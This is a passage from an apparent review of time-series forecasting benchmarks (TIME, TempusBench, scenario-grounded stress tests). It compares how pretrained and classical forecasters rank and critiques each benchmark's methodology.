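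TIME also carries out much of what Saqur and colleagues propose. The team splits each series into trend, season and remainder, and labels it on seven properties such as seasonal strength and stationarity. Most models had similar errors on weakly seasonal series, about 0.7 of the naive forecast's, but their errors differed far more on strongly seasonal ones. This complicates the case against periodic data, since strong cycles can help separate good forecasters from weak ones, at least across many datasets and among pretrained models. The problem with the standard suite may be that it has so few different cycles, which every model can learn from years of the same series.

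Rankings also depended on whether the series were stationary. Chronos-2 ranked first on stationary series and TimesFM 2.5 on non-stationary ones. Toto ranked sixth on stationary series and third on non-stationary ones. Averaging over individual series gave a different overall order from averaging over tasks, and the team does not settle which is right.

TIME has no classical or task-trained competitor apart from the seasonal naive forecast, so it can't show whether a tuned linear model would do as well. It also removes series that look like pure noise and replaces extreme outliers, which probably makes the tasks easier than forecasting raw data. Even so, some models scored well with nearly flat forecasts of erratic series. In one window TimesFM 2.5 had a MASE of 0.662 but missed the spikes entirely, which is the problem Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto describe.

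### TempusBench: automatic tuning

Goktas and colleagues address unequal tuning. They collected 73 new datasets and compared 53 models. For every model with hyperparameters, the software tries each combination on a series of validation periods, always training on earlier data, and keeps the combination with the lowest absolute error.

Pretrained models lead here too. On single-series tasks, TiRex wins 75.1% of its comparisons on MAE and TimesFM 2.5 wins 73.3%. iTransformer (44.2%), a support vector machine (43.8%) and ARIMA (43.2%) are nearly tied. On tasks with several channels, iTransformer is well ahead of ARIMA, with a win rate of 45.5% compared with 33.2%. ARIMA does better when the task includes outside variables, winning 58.9% of its comparisons while iTransformer wins 38.4%.

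Several results look like software faults. The 50-million-parameter and 200-million-parameter versions of Time-MoE have identical win rates on every measure in all three task groups, so the code probably ran the same model twice. Sundial wins about 3% of its single-series comparisons, compared with 54% on fev-bench. N-HiTS, a network related to N-BEATS, falls from 55% on multichannel tasks to 7.5% on tasks with outside variables. A fault in one model also raises the win rates of all the others. The tables don't give margins or intervals, so small differences, such as the one between iTransformer and ARIMA, mean little.

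TempusBench's horizons run from 4 to 64 steps, so its results on tuning and new data don't cover forecasts of 96 to 720 steps.

### Stress tests

Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, proposed stress tests based on specific scenarios. They cite the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when record heating demand coincided with power plant failures and sensor outages, and the Covid lockdowns, which multiplied the errors of well-calibrated demand models. A model's average error over ordinary months gives little information about how it performs during such events, and adding random noise to the inputs doesn't imitate them.

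Their test case starts from a real or simulated window X and its target Y. An explicit rule φ with settings Θ produces the disturbed input

X̃ = φ(X; Θ)

To imitate a drifting sensor, for instance, φ could add a·(i − i₀) to one channel at every step i after i₀. The researcher would then plot the error against the drift rate a, and an operator could read off how much drift the model tolerates. Zhao and colleagues want every benchmark to cover four families of failure:

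| | One channel | Several channels |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | A sudden spike in demand | Sensors that normally move together stop doing so |
| Lasting | A permanent change of level, with missing readings | A fault that spreads through a network |

They answer three objections. They argue that the next disaster may be unlike any on record, so even larger models trained on many past disasters may not be prepared for it. They defend using invented events, despite the worry that these are less realistic than historical ones, because real disasters are too rare to test a model thoroughly. They add that the organisers can hold back some combinations of settings if developers tune their models to the published ones.

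The reply about realism is the weakest. Simulating a heat wave means changing the target as well as the input, so the designer must decide how demand would have responded. A model could then score well by matching the designer's assumptions. Zhao and colleagues also present stress tests as a defence against contaminated training data, because no model was trained on the disturbed input. But when the rule disturbs only the input, the correct answer is still the original Y, and a model that has memorised Y keeps its advantage. The paper proposes these tests without datasets or results, so it is not yet known how any forecaster would perform on them.

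### Whether the old rankings carry over

None of the three new benchmarks includes DLinear, so they can't show whether its 2022 wins extend to new data. PatchTST appears in fev-bench and iTransformer in TempusBench, but never both in the same table. (TempusBench's PatchTST-FM and PatchTST-Granite are pretrained models that share the name.)

Five kinds of model appear in both Saqur and colleagues' ETT table and TempusBench. TTM is a family of small pretrained mixers, and MOMENT is a pretrained Transformer; the table uses the best version of each. The ETT column shows MSE averaged over the four sets and four horizons, and the TempusBench column shows win rates on MAE for single-series tasks.

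| Model | ETT, mean MSE (lower is better) | TempusBench, win rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TTM | **0.332** | 36.2% |
| Autoregression (Auto-AR on ETT, ARIMA on TempusBench) | 0.336 | 43.2% |
| MOMENT | 0.343 | 35.5% |
| iTransformer | 0.384 | 44.2% |
| TimesFM (200 million parameters) | 0.411 | **63.6%** |

The ranking on the new datasets is nearly the reverse of the ranking on ETT. TimesFM moves from last on ETT, where it is 22% behind autoregression, to first. The comparison is rough because the horizons, error measures and code all differ, and Saqur and colleagues copied most of the ETT scores from other papers. They label TimesFM as untrained on ETT but don't apply that label to TTM or MOMENT, which may have had extra training on ETT. Even so, the comparison gives no support for choosing a forecaster for new data by its rank on ETT.

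A cleaner check would compare how PatchTST ranks against the classical models on the seven ETT and Weather tasks in fev-bench with how it ranks against them on the other 93 tasks. Shchur and colleagues publish every model's score on every task, so anyone can already do this.
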